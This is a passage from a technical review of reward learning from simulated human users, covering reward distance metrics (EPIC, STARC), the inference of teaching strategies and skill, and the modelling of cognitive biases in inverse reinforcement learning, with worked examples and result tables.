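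EPIC can distinguish rewards that regret would treat as equal. In one pair of small grid worlds, the two rewards have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the robot can slip, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a penalty to stay away from a cliff.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that EPIC limits the regret:

regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

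K is at least 1 and measures how well the chosen set of moves covers the moves that the optimal policies make. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is at least 1,600 times the size of the reward function, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is very small. If the coverage is adequate, the bound still guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in an environment the learner has never seen.

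They tested this in a maze where a simulated robot has to get round a wall, and then moved the wall. The table shows how far each reward function is from the true one, measured on randomly chosen actions, and the true return of policies trained on it (closer to zero is better).

| Reward function | EPIC distance | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
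| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", designed to fool the distance | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance also gave good returns in both mazes. The true reward came third in the test maze, which must be due to the training, since no policy can beat the best one for the true reward. The method used to learn two of the rewards from demonstrations also trains a policy alongside each reward. Those policies did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, and the failure appeared only when Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch.

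The Mirage reward function shows the main weakness of EPIC. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random actions rarely lead there, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.017 when measured on random actions. It rises to 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert actions. A policy trained on a learned reward will move toward such places. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* explains that this shift away from the training data is why low training error does not guarantee low regret.

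### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues have two main complaints about EPIC. It can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies the same way, because it does not remove redistribution. Its bound also compares regret with the size of the reward function, when what matters is how much of the available reward the robot loses. Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), removes both shaping and redistribution, divides by the size of what remains, and measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first step is

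c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The average is over the states S′ that the action can lead to next. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

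In 49,152 comparisons between rewards in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, and EPIC distances had a correlation of 0.778. Changing how EPIC scales and compares the standard forms cut its correlation to 0.052. In a continuous task with a robot arm, STARC put four alternative rewards in the expected order of distance from the true one. But it estimated a distance of about 0.9 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose correct distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which always pushes the estimate upwards. Such estimates can be used to rank learners but not to show that a learner has recovered the reward.

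Gleave and colleagues showed that no distance can have a lower limit on regret in every environment, because if the next state is random whatever the robot does, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower limit by giving up some generality and using the transition probabilities of one particular environment. Skalse and colleagues reply that an experimenter can use those of the environment where the robot will work. That works for a known second kitchen, but it leaves the transfer problem unsolved for kitchens that nobody has described yet.

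Both distances also need the true reward function, so they are well suited to tests on simulated users. Recent papers nevertheless use various measures. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports expected value difference, a form of regret, in grid worlds with a known reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects that approach because training policies for long, continuous tasks takes too much computation. It uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two reward functions rank a set of trajectories.

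*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports the same coefficient for a new method and four rivals in three simulated movement tasks. The new method came first in two tasks, with 0.72 and 0.63, but in the third it scored 0.60 against 0.88 for the best rival. The comparison used trajectories the learners had encountered during training, so a Mirage-like error somewhere they never visited would not have lowered the score.

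## Simulated users who demonstrate in different ways

Most of the populations described so far vary only in what the users want. People also differ in how they demonstrate it, and in Milli and Dragan's simulations, mixing literal and pedagogic users lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) gave every simulated user a teaching strategy as well as a reward. They compared robots that assume everyone uses the same strategy with a robot that infers each user's strategy.

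### Inferring the reward and the strategy together

A teaching strategy is a rule for choosing what to show. Write ψ for the strategy and π(a | s, θ, ψ) for the probability that a user with reward parameters θ and strategy ψ takes action a in state s. A robot that assumes a single strategy puts the same ψ into the formula for every user and updates only its beliefs about θ. The joint learner starts with a probability for every pair of θ and ψ, and updates them all after each action:

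b_new(θ, ψ) ∝ b(θ, ψ) π(a | s, θ, ψ)

Adding these up over ψ gives the probability of each θ. Losey and O'Malley also tested a learner between these two, called Prior, which averages over the strategies with fixed weights b₀(ψ):

P(a | s, θ) = Σ_ψ π(a | s, θ, ψ) b₀(ψ)

Prior allows for every strategy but never works out which one the current user has.

Their first test is a sorting task. The user points at one screw as an example of a short one, and the robot sorts ten screws into short and long. θ is the length that separates short from long. Some users tend to point near this boundary, choosing a screw of length a with probability proportional to exp(−½|θ − a|). Others point at random, with a weight of 0.9 for each short screw and 0.1 for each long one.

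To see how the learners differ, suppose the screws have lengths 1 to 10 and the boundary is equally likely to be 4 or 8. The user's boundary is 8, and the user points at random at screws 4, 1 and 7, in that order. The table shows the probability that each robot assigns to the correct boundary.

| Robot | After screw 4 | After screw 1 | After screw 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes users point near the boundary | 13% | 2% | 6% |
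| Prior, half weight on each strategy | 25% | 14% | 35% |
| Joint learner | 25% | 19% | 47% |
| Knows that this user points at random | 36% | 24% | 62% |

The first two screws mislead every robot, because both are short whether the boundary is 4 or 8, and a user who points at random among the short screws is more likely to pick any given one when there are fewer of them. The robot that assumes the user points near the boundary is misled most. After the first screw, the joint learner assigns random pointing a probability of 76% if the boundary is 8, since a user pointing near 8 would rarely choose screw 4, and 44% if the boundary is 4. By the third screw, its overall probability of random pointing is 73%, while Prior's is still 50%.

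Losey and O'Malley ran the task with 100,000 simulated users, each of whom stayed with the robot for several rounds. When the two strategies were equally common, the joint learner missorted fewer screws than Prior or either robot that assumed a single strategy. In the first round, it did exactly as well as Prior because it had no earlier actions to infer the user's strategy from.

### When the robot's prior is wrong

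In another version, 90% of users pointed near the boundary, but Prior and the joint learner both started by giving each strategy a probability of one half. Prior did worse than the robot that assumed everybody points near the boundary. That assumption was right for 90% of users, while Prior kept treating the two strategies as equally likely. Over the rounds, the joint learner's performance approached that of an ideal robot that knew each user's strategy.

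The robot could recover because its prior was off by only a fixed factor. The true odds were 9 to 1 and the robot started at 1 to 1, so the user's actions had to shift the odds by a factor of nine. In the ten-screw example, suppose the robot knows the boundary is 8. A user who points near the boundary is 2.4 times as likely to choose screw 8 as one who points at random, so three such choices shift the odds by a factor of 13. Recovery takes longer when the robot also has to learn the boundary.

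The user must also keep the same strategy for long enough. Losey and O'Malley assume that users do, and that the robot's actions don't affect their strategy. They suggest adding a forgetting factor for users whose strategy changes. This may often be necessary, since a teacher who sees the robot make a mistake has a reason to try a different strategy.

### The gridworld study

In their larger study, Losey and O'Malley used strategies on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. The user labels every cell of an 8-by-8 grid with a move, choosing each move with probability

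π(a | s, θ, ψ) ∝ exp(β [Q(s, a; θ) + ψ (R(s′) − R(s))])

R(s) is the reward of the current cell and R(s′) is the reward of the cell the move leads to. The rationality coefficient β is α in their notation. When ψ is 0, the formula describes an ordinary Boltzmann-rational user. A positive ψ biases the user towards neighbouring cells with higher rewards, and a negative ψ towards cells with lower rewards, as a teacher might do to show the robot what to avoid.

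The experiment covered grids with 4, 8 or 16 features and users with β of 5, 10 or 20. Each of the nine combinations had 100 users, and each user had a new random grid, new reward parameters and a strategy drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Four robots learned from the same users. One knew the true strategy, one always assumed −1, one always assumed +1, and the fourth, the joint learner, inferred the strategy.

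The joint learner had a significantly lower policy loss (regret) than either fixed robot in all nine combinations. Its reward error, the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, was also significantly lower in eight of them. The exception was the combination with the most weights to learn and the noisiest users (16 features and β = 5), where its reward error did not differ significantly from that of the robot that assumed +1 (p = 0.498).

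The grid study omits two obvious baselines. The first is a robot that assumes ψ is 0, which is both the standard assumption and the middle of this population. That assumption would be wrong by only 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for the fixed robots, which assumed +1 or −1. The second is Prior, which was competitive in the screw task when its weights were right. The results therefore show that inferring the strategy works better than assuming an extreme one, but not how much it would improve on ordinary IRL.

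### Which strategies the robot confuses

Strategy error is the distance between the inferred ψ and the true one. The joint learner's strategy error was significantly higher with 16 features than with fewer, and with users at β = 20 than with noisier ones. The second result is surprising, because reliable users are usually easier to learn from. Losey and O'Malley explain that at β = 20, users with different positive values of ψ gave similar demonstrations, so the robot could not tell them apart.

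For example, suppose a user is choosing between two moves. The better move is worth 0.1 more in the long run and leads to a cell with a reward 0.2 higher than the current cell's, while the other leads to a cell with a reward 0.2 lower. The table gives the probability that the user takes the better move.

| | ψ = −1 | ψ = −0.5 | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
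| β = 20 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

At β = 5, the robot can distinguish a ψ of 0.5 from a ψ of 1 if it sees enough choices like this one. At β = 20, both users take the better move almost every time, so they are hard to tell apart. A negative ψ is easier to detect because it opposes the long-run value and can reverse the user's choice.

The average strategy error therefore combines users whose strategies the robot identifies well with users whose strategies it confuses. If most users had a positive ψ, the average would be higher with the same robot. The confusion may do little harm. If two strategies produce the same demonstrations for every reward, the robot will infer the same reward whichever one it assumes. This fits Losey and O'Malley's finding that assuming +1 worked better than assuming −1, which they attribute to the robot correctly interpreting demonstrations from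 a wider range of users when it assumes +1. However, they broke down only the strategy error by type of user, so the robot could still serve one group badly without this being visible in the average policy loss.

### Users who follow none of the strategies

Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that a real user may follow none of the strategies in the robot's model, and that this is often unavoidable. To test robustness, they replaced a growing share of the users' moves with random ones, which the robot did not expect. With 8 features and β = 10, the joint learner's strategy error rose in proportion to their share, but its policy loss stayed close to that of the robot that knew the true strategy.

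This is a fairly easy test, because random moves don't favour any particular wrong reward. A user with a consistent strategy that the robot doesn't model can mislead it in the same direction every time. Experimenters have found such strategies in a task much like screw sorting. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each person first arranged photos of objects in order of graspability, then labelled them and held up a selection for the robot. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable. Nobody started near their own boundary between graspable and not graspable. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear examples.

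Suppose a user in the ten-screw example also starts with the clearest cases, pointing at screws 1, 2 and 3 when the boundary is 8. The joint learner then assigns a probability of 92% to random pointing and 86% to the wrong boundary, because its model includes no teacher who starts this way. It will correct itself if the user moves on to longer screws, but a robot that acts before then will use the wrong boundary.

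Khan and colleagues sorted the full lessons into three patterns. Fourteen people started at the extremes and worked inwards, another fourteen went along the scale from one end to the other, and three showed only graspable objects. Those three were all allowed to explain their choices in their own words, which the simulated screw sorters can't do. Losey and O'Malley suggest using data from earlier trials to add missing strategies to the robot's model, and the graspability lessons would be a good source of that data.

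### Users with different levels of skill

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, use neural networks to infer goals and strategies from varied demonstrators. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, study users who differ in skill. Their simulated users steer a robot across a map with roads, restricted areas, slow zones and busy zones. Each user has five preference weights and a rationality coefficient that represents skill. The robot infers the weights and the coefficient from 20 trips.

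A comparison robot inferred the preferences assuming a fixed skill level. Its regret, measured as the normalised difference between state values under the true and inferred preferences, was about 100 times as high as the joint learner's. This is close to a worst case, because Carreno-Medrano and colleagues always chose the assumed level from the wrong group, for example by treating a novice as an expert or as moderately skilled. In a mixed population, a single assumed level would be about right for some users.

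In these tests, the robot had a list of 30 to 120 possible combinations of preferences and skill, and the user's true combination was always on it. When the experimenters drew users from outside the longest list, regret was about six times as high and the average error in estimated skill tripled. In a single environment, they then lengthened the list from 20 sets of preferences to as many as 100. Regret rose slightly for users on the list and fell slightly for users missing from it. An experimenter who tests only on listed users would therefore tend to choose a list that is too short for users who aren't on it.

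Searching a continuous range of preferences and skill does not require a list of possible users, but it took about four times as long as the list method. For users missing from the list, the list method had about 2.5 times the regret of the continuous search after 40 trips, although average cosine alignment was nearly the same (0.88 and 0.90).

A continuous range doesn't resolve every ambiguity. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied the list method to one recorded trip from each of six real people. The robot could explain one person's driving as either skilled and indifferent to the preferred roads or unskilled and indifferent to the restricted areas. The experimenters didn't know the person's true preferences, so they couldn't check which explanation was right.

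Both joint learners depend on a formula for how a given strategy or level of skill produces actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes only a limit on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing. The demonstrators share a reward function but differ in skill. If one person always picks option A and loses at most 0.1, then B can be worth at most 0.1 more than A. If another always picks B and loses at most 0.3, then A can be worth at most 0.3 more than B. The method keeps every reward function that satisfies all these limits.

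Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy learner can keep a constant error on data that would make their own method's error arbitrarily small, even if the learner has a separate rationality coefficient for each demonstrator. This is because the learner tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. However, Kim and colleagues' method needs the stated limits to be true, because overestimating someone's skill can rule out the correct reward. It also pools evidence from people who want the same thing, so it would have to treat each user separately in a population like Losey and O'Malley's, where everyone has a different reward.

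### Learning from examples of behaviour and reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supervised Reward Inference* that a person's behaviour alone is generally not enough to infer both the reward and the rule behind it. A researcher must either assume the rule or learn it from extra data. They learn it from a large set of examples in which the reward behind each behaviour is known. They train a neural network to predict the reward of any state from a user's trajectories, minimising the average squared error. For a new user, the network predicts the rewards and ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy.

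They tested this on a simulated robot arm that either reaches for a point or moves an object to it. Some demonstrators gestured towards the goal without touching the object. Others added heavy noise to their actions or reached for a point offset from the goal. In the hardest version, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal. The score measures how close the hand or object is to the goal, averaged over time, with 0 for the starting distance and 1 for the goal. The table shows scores on the reaching task after training on the mirrored and circled demonstrations. Each training task has a different goal.

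| Training tasks | 100 labelled states per task | 1,000 per task | 10,000 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.495 | 0.792 | 0.812 |
| 320 | 0.780 | 0.866 | 0.893 |
| 1,280 | 0.860 | 0.916 | 0.930 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.957. More variety in the tasks helped more than additional labels for the same tasks. The network did better with 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 tasks (100 per task) than with 800,000 labels spread over 80 tasks. When demonstrators only gestured towards the goal, the network scored 0.822 in the object-moving task, compared with 0.903 for the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored about zero in that task and below zero in the mirrored reaching task. Their low scores are unsurprising because they had no examples linking behaviour to reward and assumed that demonstrators were showing the task correctly.

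Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data, the network's prediction approaches the average reward function given the observed behaviour, and its policies approach the best expected return. The proof requires a sufficiently flexible network, training states that cover every state the robot might reach, and training examples drawn from the same distribution as the users the robot will meet. The training population therefore serves as both the prior and the assumed human model.

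Suppose everybody in the training set reaches for the mirror image of their goal. If a new user reaches directly for a goal 20 cm to the right of centre, the network will place it 20 cm to the left. If half the training users mirror their goals and goals are equally common on both sides, the network's best prediction is an average of the two reward functions, and the robot will go to the wrong side for about half the users. More reaches from the same user for the same goal won't help, because a direct reach for a goal on the right looks the same as a mirrored reach for a goal on the left. Schwarzer and colleagues report scores for one kind of behaviour at a time, so they don't measure how well the method works on a mixture of behaviours.

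The training states have to be chosen as carefully as the simulated users. When they missed regions that the robot later explored, it could find places where the predicted reward was wrongly high, as with the Mirage reward. In the object-moving task, the network also tended to use its limited capacity to predict the bonus for success rather than the smaller rewards that guide the arm towards the object. The resulting policies often failed to pick the object up, so the experimenters gradually increased the share of object-moving states during training.

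These examples came from simulated users, whose rewards the experimenters knew exactly. To collect such examples from people, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest either asking participants to pursue a known reward, or recording everyday behaviour and estimating the goals afterwards from labels, speech or facial expressions. The first option, like Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase, leaves out people's own goals. With the second, the network will learn any consistent error in the estimates.

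## Simulated users with systematic planning biases

Schwarzer and colleagues' simulated arm circled the mirror image of its goal, an error people rarely make. Chan and colleagues instead gave each simulated user one error that psychologists have documented in people, such as short-sightedness or undue optimism. They measured how much a learner could infer from each kind of user when it modeled the bias correctly, and how much worse it did when it treated the bias as random noise.

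### One formula, eight ways to get it wrong

A rational user can plan with the Bellman update, a calculation that improves a rough estimate of each state's value round by round. For every action available in a state, the planner looks at the states the action could lead to. It adds the reward for each move to the discounted value of the state it leads to, and averages these totals according to their probabilities. The best action's average becomes the state's new value:

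V_new(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The planner repeats this until the values stop changing, then picks the best action in each state. Chan and colleagues made each kind of biased user by changing one part of the formula.

| User | Change to the Bellman update |
|---|---|
| Noisy (Boltzmann) | Replaces the maximum with an average that favours better actions, and picks actions by the Boltzmann formula |
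| Believes in control over chance | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales, so a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Over-optimistic | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales; a negative ω gives a pessimist |
| Loss-averse | Replaces a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss of size r with −c log(1 + r) |
| Cares about peaks | Replaces the sum of rewards with something closer to the largest single reward |
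| Short-sighted (discount) | Lowers γ |
| Short-sighted (horizon) | Stops after h rounds, so rewards more than h steps away count for nothing |
| Hyperbolic | Replaces r + γV(s′) with (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)), which discounts steeply at first and then more gently |

For example, an action might have a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1 and an 80% chance of nothing. An optimist with ω = 3.16 plans as if the chance of success were about 85%. A user who believes in control over chance, with n = 2, treats the 80% outcome as 94% likely.

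### The test in random environments

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led randomly to one of two states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward vectors. The learner saw demonstrations of 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the posterior exactly, so approximation errors could not affect the comparison.

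The score was log loss, which falls as the learner gives the true reward vector more probability. A learner that ignored the data and treated all 64 vectors as equally likely would score about 4.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Narrowing them to eight equally likely vectors, including the true one, would lower the score to 2.08.

When the learner knew the user's bias and its strength and had enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than rational behaviour. The advantage was largest with 30 steps. An analysis of variance on the 30-step demonstrations, with each bias at its best setting, found a significant effect of user type (F(8, 806372) = 6102.93, p < 0.001), though even a tiny difference would be significant with a sample that large. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

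The three best users were the optimist with ω = 3.16, the user with n = 0.1 from the control-over-chance family, and the noisy user with β = 10. The second gives little support to the claim that an illusion of control is informative, because an n below 1 makes outcomes seem *more* random than they are. A user with n = 0.1 treats an 80% chance as about 53%.

### Why errors can reveal more

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a reward and a demonstration, it is

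I(θ; ξ) = H(θ) − H(θ | ξ)

H(θ) is the learner's uncertainty before the demonstration, which is 4.16 nats in the random environments. H(θ | ξ) is its average uncertainty afterwards. If the learner's model of the user is correct, the log loss equals H(θ | ξ). The best possible log loss therefore depends on how much the user's behaviour changes when the reward changes.

A rational user may behave the same way under different rewards. For example, if one action earns θ, which could be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and another earns nothing, a rational user always takes the first, so no number of demonstrations will reveal θ. A noisy user with β = 1 takes the worthless action 27% of the time if θ is 1, but only 12%, 5% and 2% of the time if θ is 2, 3 and 4, so the frequency of mistakes reveals θ. Chan and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that a noisy user's policy can identify the reward completely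 while a rational user's reveals nothing.

The proof is about the user's exact action probabilities, which a learner can only estimate from a demonstration. With β = 10, the same user would make a mistake about once in 22,000 choices even if θ were 1, so a learner could infer almost nothing from 30 steps in this example.

Other biases reveal the reward without adding noise. Chan and colleagues repeated the test on a 5-by-5 frozen lake with two reward cells, 25 possible reward pairs and a penalty of 10 for falling into a hole. The user slips sideways on a fifth of moves. In some cells, a rational user moves away from a nearby hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist risks the hole to head for the larger one. A user who plans only five steps ahead goes for a small nearby reward unless it is worth zero, whereas a rational user would go for the larger reward either way. The results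 closely resembled those from the random environments.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that watching several less skilled experts as well as an optimal one can significantly shrink the feasible set.

Chan and colleagues argue that a robot may need to know the reward even if rational behaviour is the same for every reward, because copying that behaviour may fail when the environment changes. In a simplified version of their example, one button gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and another gives a reward of −1. Every rational user presses the first. Later, the first button gives nothing, while the second gives θ with probability 2/7 and −1 otherwise. Pressing the second button is now worthwhile only if θ is at least 3, and the robot cannot tell from the earlier demonstrations whether it is.

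### A driver who plans too few steps ahead

In the driving test, a car moved into a lane between two slower cars. The four candidate rewards differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, made the first move of that plan, then planned again.

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the reward. A shorter horizon of 3 or 5 made the drivers' preferences visible, because those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged.

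Chan and colleagues measured log loss with an approximate Bayesian method. They then used a second method to produce a single estimate of the weights, and measured the estimate's cosine alignment and the return from driving by it. A return of 1 is optimal, and 0 is the return from driving straight ahead at constant speed.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine alignment | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
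| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Assigning equal probability to four rewards gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The learner's loss for the driver with the longest horizon was close to this, so it learned almost nothing from that driver. Narrowing the four rewards to two, without being able to choose between them, would give a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, which is about the learner's loss for a horizon of 3.

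The returns differ much less than the alignments, and the highest return came from a horizon of 5, not 3. Chan and colleagues also tried the second method on only one true reward, and they started its search from the correct weights to avoid poor local solutions. Its figures therefore support the claim that short-sighted drivers are easier to learn from, but less strongly than the log losses do.

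### Mistaking a bias for noise

These advantages depend on the learner having a correct model of how the user plans. When Chan and colleagues replaced that model with a Boltzmann model (β = 10), inference became much worse in both the random environments and the driving task. The drop was much larger than the differences between biases that were modelled correctly. In some cases the learner did worse than its prior.

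Demonstrations can make a learner's predictions worse if it assumes the wrong model of the user. In a small example, a user can walk to a near treasure worth 2 or a far one worth either 4 or 1, with equal probability. The user is too short-sighted to notice the far treasure and always goes to the near one. A learner that models this short-sightedness gets no information about the far treasure and keeps its prior log loss of 0.69. A learner that assumes β = 10 assigns almost all its probability to the far treasure being worth 1. This is correct half the time, but when the treasure is worth 4 the learner's log loss is 20, so its average log loss is 10.

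Log loss can exaggerate the practical harm because it penalizes confident mistakes without limit, but regret also rises here. Without any data, the learner would choose the far treasure, whose expected value is 2.5, and have an average regret of 0.5. After the misleading demonstration, it chooses the near one, and its average regret is 1.

Chan and colleagues also tested learners given the correct type of bias but the wrong strength. These often did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing the two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon, also did less harm than assuming noise.

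This makes approximate models look useful, but they are being compared with a model that can perform worse than learning from no data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from a user's irrationality still requires a precise model of it. A designer who knows the type of bias could let the learner infer its strength along with the reward, much as Losey and O'Malley's joint learner inferred teaching strategies.

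### People with several biases

In the 2021 experiments, each simulated user had a single bias that applied with the same strength at every step. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, tested 845 members of a US survey panel for 17 biases, including loss aversion, overconfidence and a preference for immediate rewards. The median person showed 10 biases, and a person at the 5th percentile showed 6. The average correlation between pairs of biases was only 0.13, so one bias predicts another poorly. Education was also a poor predictor, since biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated.

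These were survey tasks, and people may show different biases when they demonstrate a task to a robot. If they show a similar mixture, a designer faces 2¹⁷ (131,072) possible combinations before considering how strong each bias is. Related biases tend to occur together, which should make the problem smaller. Stango and Zinman reduced 29 measures of biases, skills and personality to eight underlying factors, but the four largest explained only 45% of the variation.

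Combined biases can also cancel out. For example, a person might value a future prize at 10, halve that value because of the delay, and wrongly believe that a 50% chance of winning is a certainty. They would then give up at most 5 today for the gamble. A learner that assumes no bias correctly infers that the prize is worth 10. A learner that allows for the impatience but not the optimism infers 20. Correcting one of a person's biases can therefore be worse than correcting none, and tests with one bias per user cannot detect this.

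Some learners allow for more than one bias. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer preferences together with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their algorithm explained simple grid-world choices much as human judges did, but a small number of actions was often consistent with several sets of preferences. Adding biases to the model gives each action more possible explanations, so the learner needs more demonstrations to tell them apart.

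The list of biases is also incomplete. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) covers biases in what people attend to, which none of the users in the 2021 experiments had. A person also may not show the same bias every time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns human feedback on AI systems' responses, criticises methods that assign one level of rationality to a whole scenario, which discount the answers of people who avoided the bias along with the answers of those who showed it.

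Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate. They did not test this with people. In their driving task, the informative behaviour was leaving the road, so such demonstrations might have to be done in a simulator.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A learner might infer how people plan from data instead of relying on a list of biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a learner that attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

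Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function, because for any reward function, some way of planning would produce the observed behaviour. For example, a person who maximises a reward acts the same as one who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the rewards in some tasks are known or that the person is close to optimal.

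Their learner uses a neural network whose layers imitate rounds of the Bellman update. In one version, the researchers train the network on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards so that it learns how the user plans. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward for each of 1,000 new tasks until the network's output matches the user's behaviour. In the other version, which has no known rewards, they first train the network to imitate simulated optimal users, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

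They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated user in randomly generated 14-by-14 grid worlds. Six were free of noise: an optimal user, a short-sighted one, two hyperbolic discounters, one who overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and one who underestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the reward that a planner earned using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

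| Learner | Users without noise | Noisy users | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal users | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann users | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns planning from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns planning without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal users | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning how users plan gave the best average results, mainly because it worked on both noisy and noise-free users. On noise-free users, five of whom were biased, it did no better than assuming they were optimal. The exact planner did better than both under the same wrong assumption, so Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

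A wrong model of planning did much less harm in these experiments than in the 2021 ones. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased user who eventually reaches the best square still shows the learner where that square is, and the robot can go there and stay. Their learner also saw what the user would do in every square, and was scored on the reward earned rather than on the probability assigned to the true reward function.

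The starting assumption of near-optimality was essential. Without it, the version with no known rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, although it predicted behaviour better. After the experimenters moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal user's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from optimal planning. As in Milli and Dragan's experiments, accurate predictions of users' actions did not guarantee accurate inferences about their rewards.

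Schwarzer and colleagues have since largely eliminated the loss in performance caused by the inaccurate planner on this benchmark. Their network skips the planning step and was trained on 5,000 examples with known rewards. It came close to the maximum for all 12 kinds of user and matched or beat Shah and colleagues' known-reward method on each. It still relies on new users behaving like those in training. Shah and colleagues describe even their own assumption, that a person has the same bias across many tasks, as very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

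## How errors in the human model become errors in the reward

Mistaking a bias for noise ruined the inference in Chan and colleagues' experiments but did much less harm in Shah and colleagues'. Neither result shows how accurate a human model has to be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a nearly correct model does not in general guarantee a nearly correct reward, but that it does under two further assumptions.

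### Measuring how wrong the model is

Write π*(a | s, θ) for the user's true action probabilities and π̃(a | s, θ) for the ones the learner assumes. The KL divergence between them in one state is

KL(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ_a π*(a | s, θ) ln [π*(a | s, θ) / π̃(a | s, θ)]

If a user takes the better of two actions 69% of the time and the learner expects 73%, the divergence is 0.004. If the learner expects 99%, it is 0.82. If the user does something the learner considers impossible, the divergence is infinite.

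Hong and colleagues combine these values in two ways. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all reward parameters. The weighted divergence uses only the true parameters θ* and averages over states, weighting each state by how often the user visits it.

The learner picks the single estimate θ̃ that makes the demonstrations most likely under the assumed human model. Its error is the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² from the true reward parameters θ*. Regret was rejected as a measure because it can't be bounded without knowing where the robot will work.

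### A tiny bias that reverses the answer

The negative theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. For every ε above zero, however small, there is a user with three properties:

- The worst-case divergence between this user and the assumed model is below ε.
- Every action in the demonstrations is the user's most likely action under the true reward, so the learner has not simply been unlucky.
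- The squared error of the estimate is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values.

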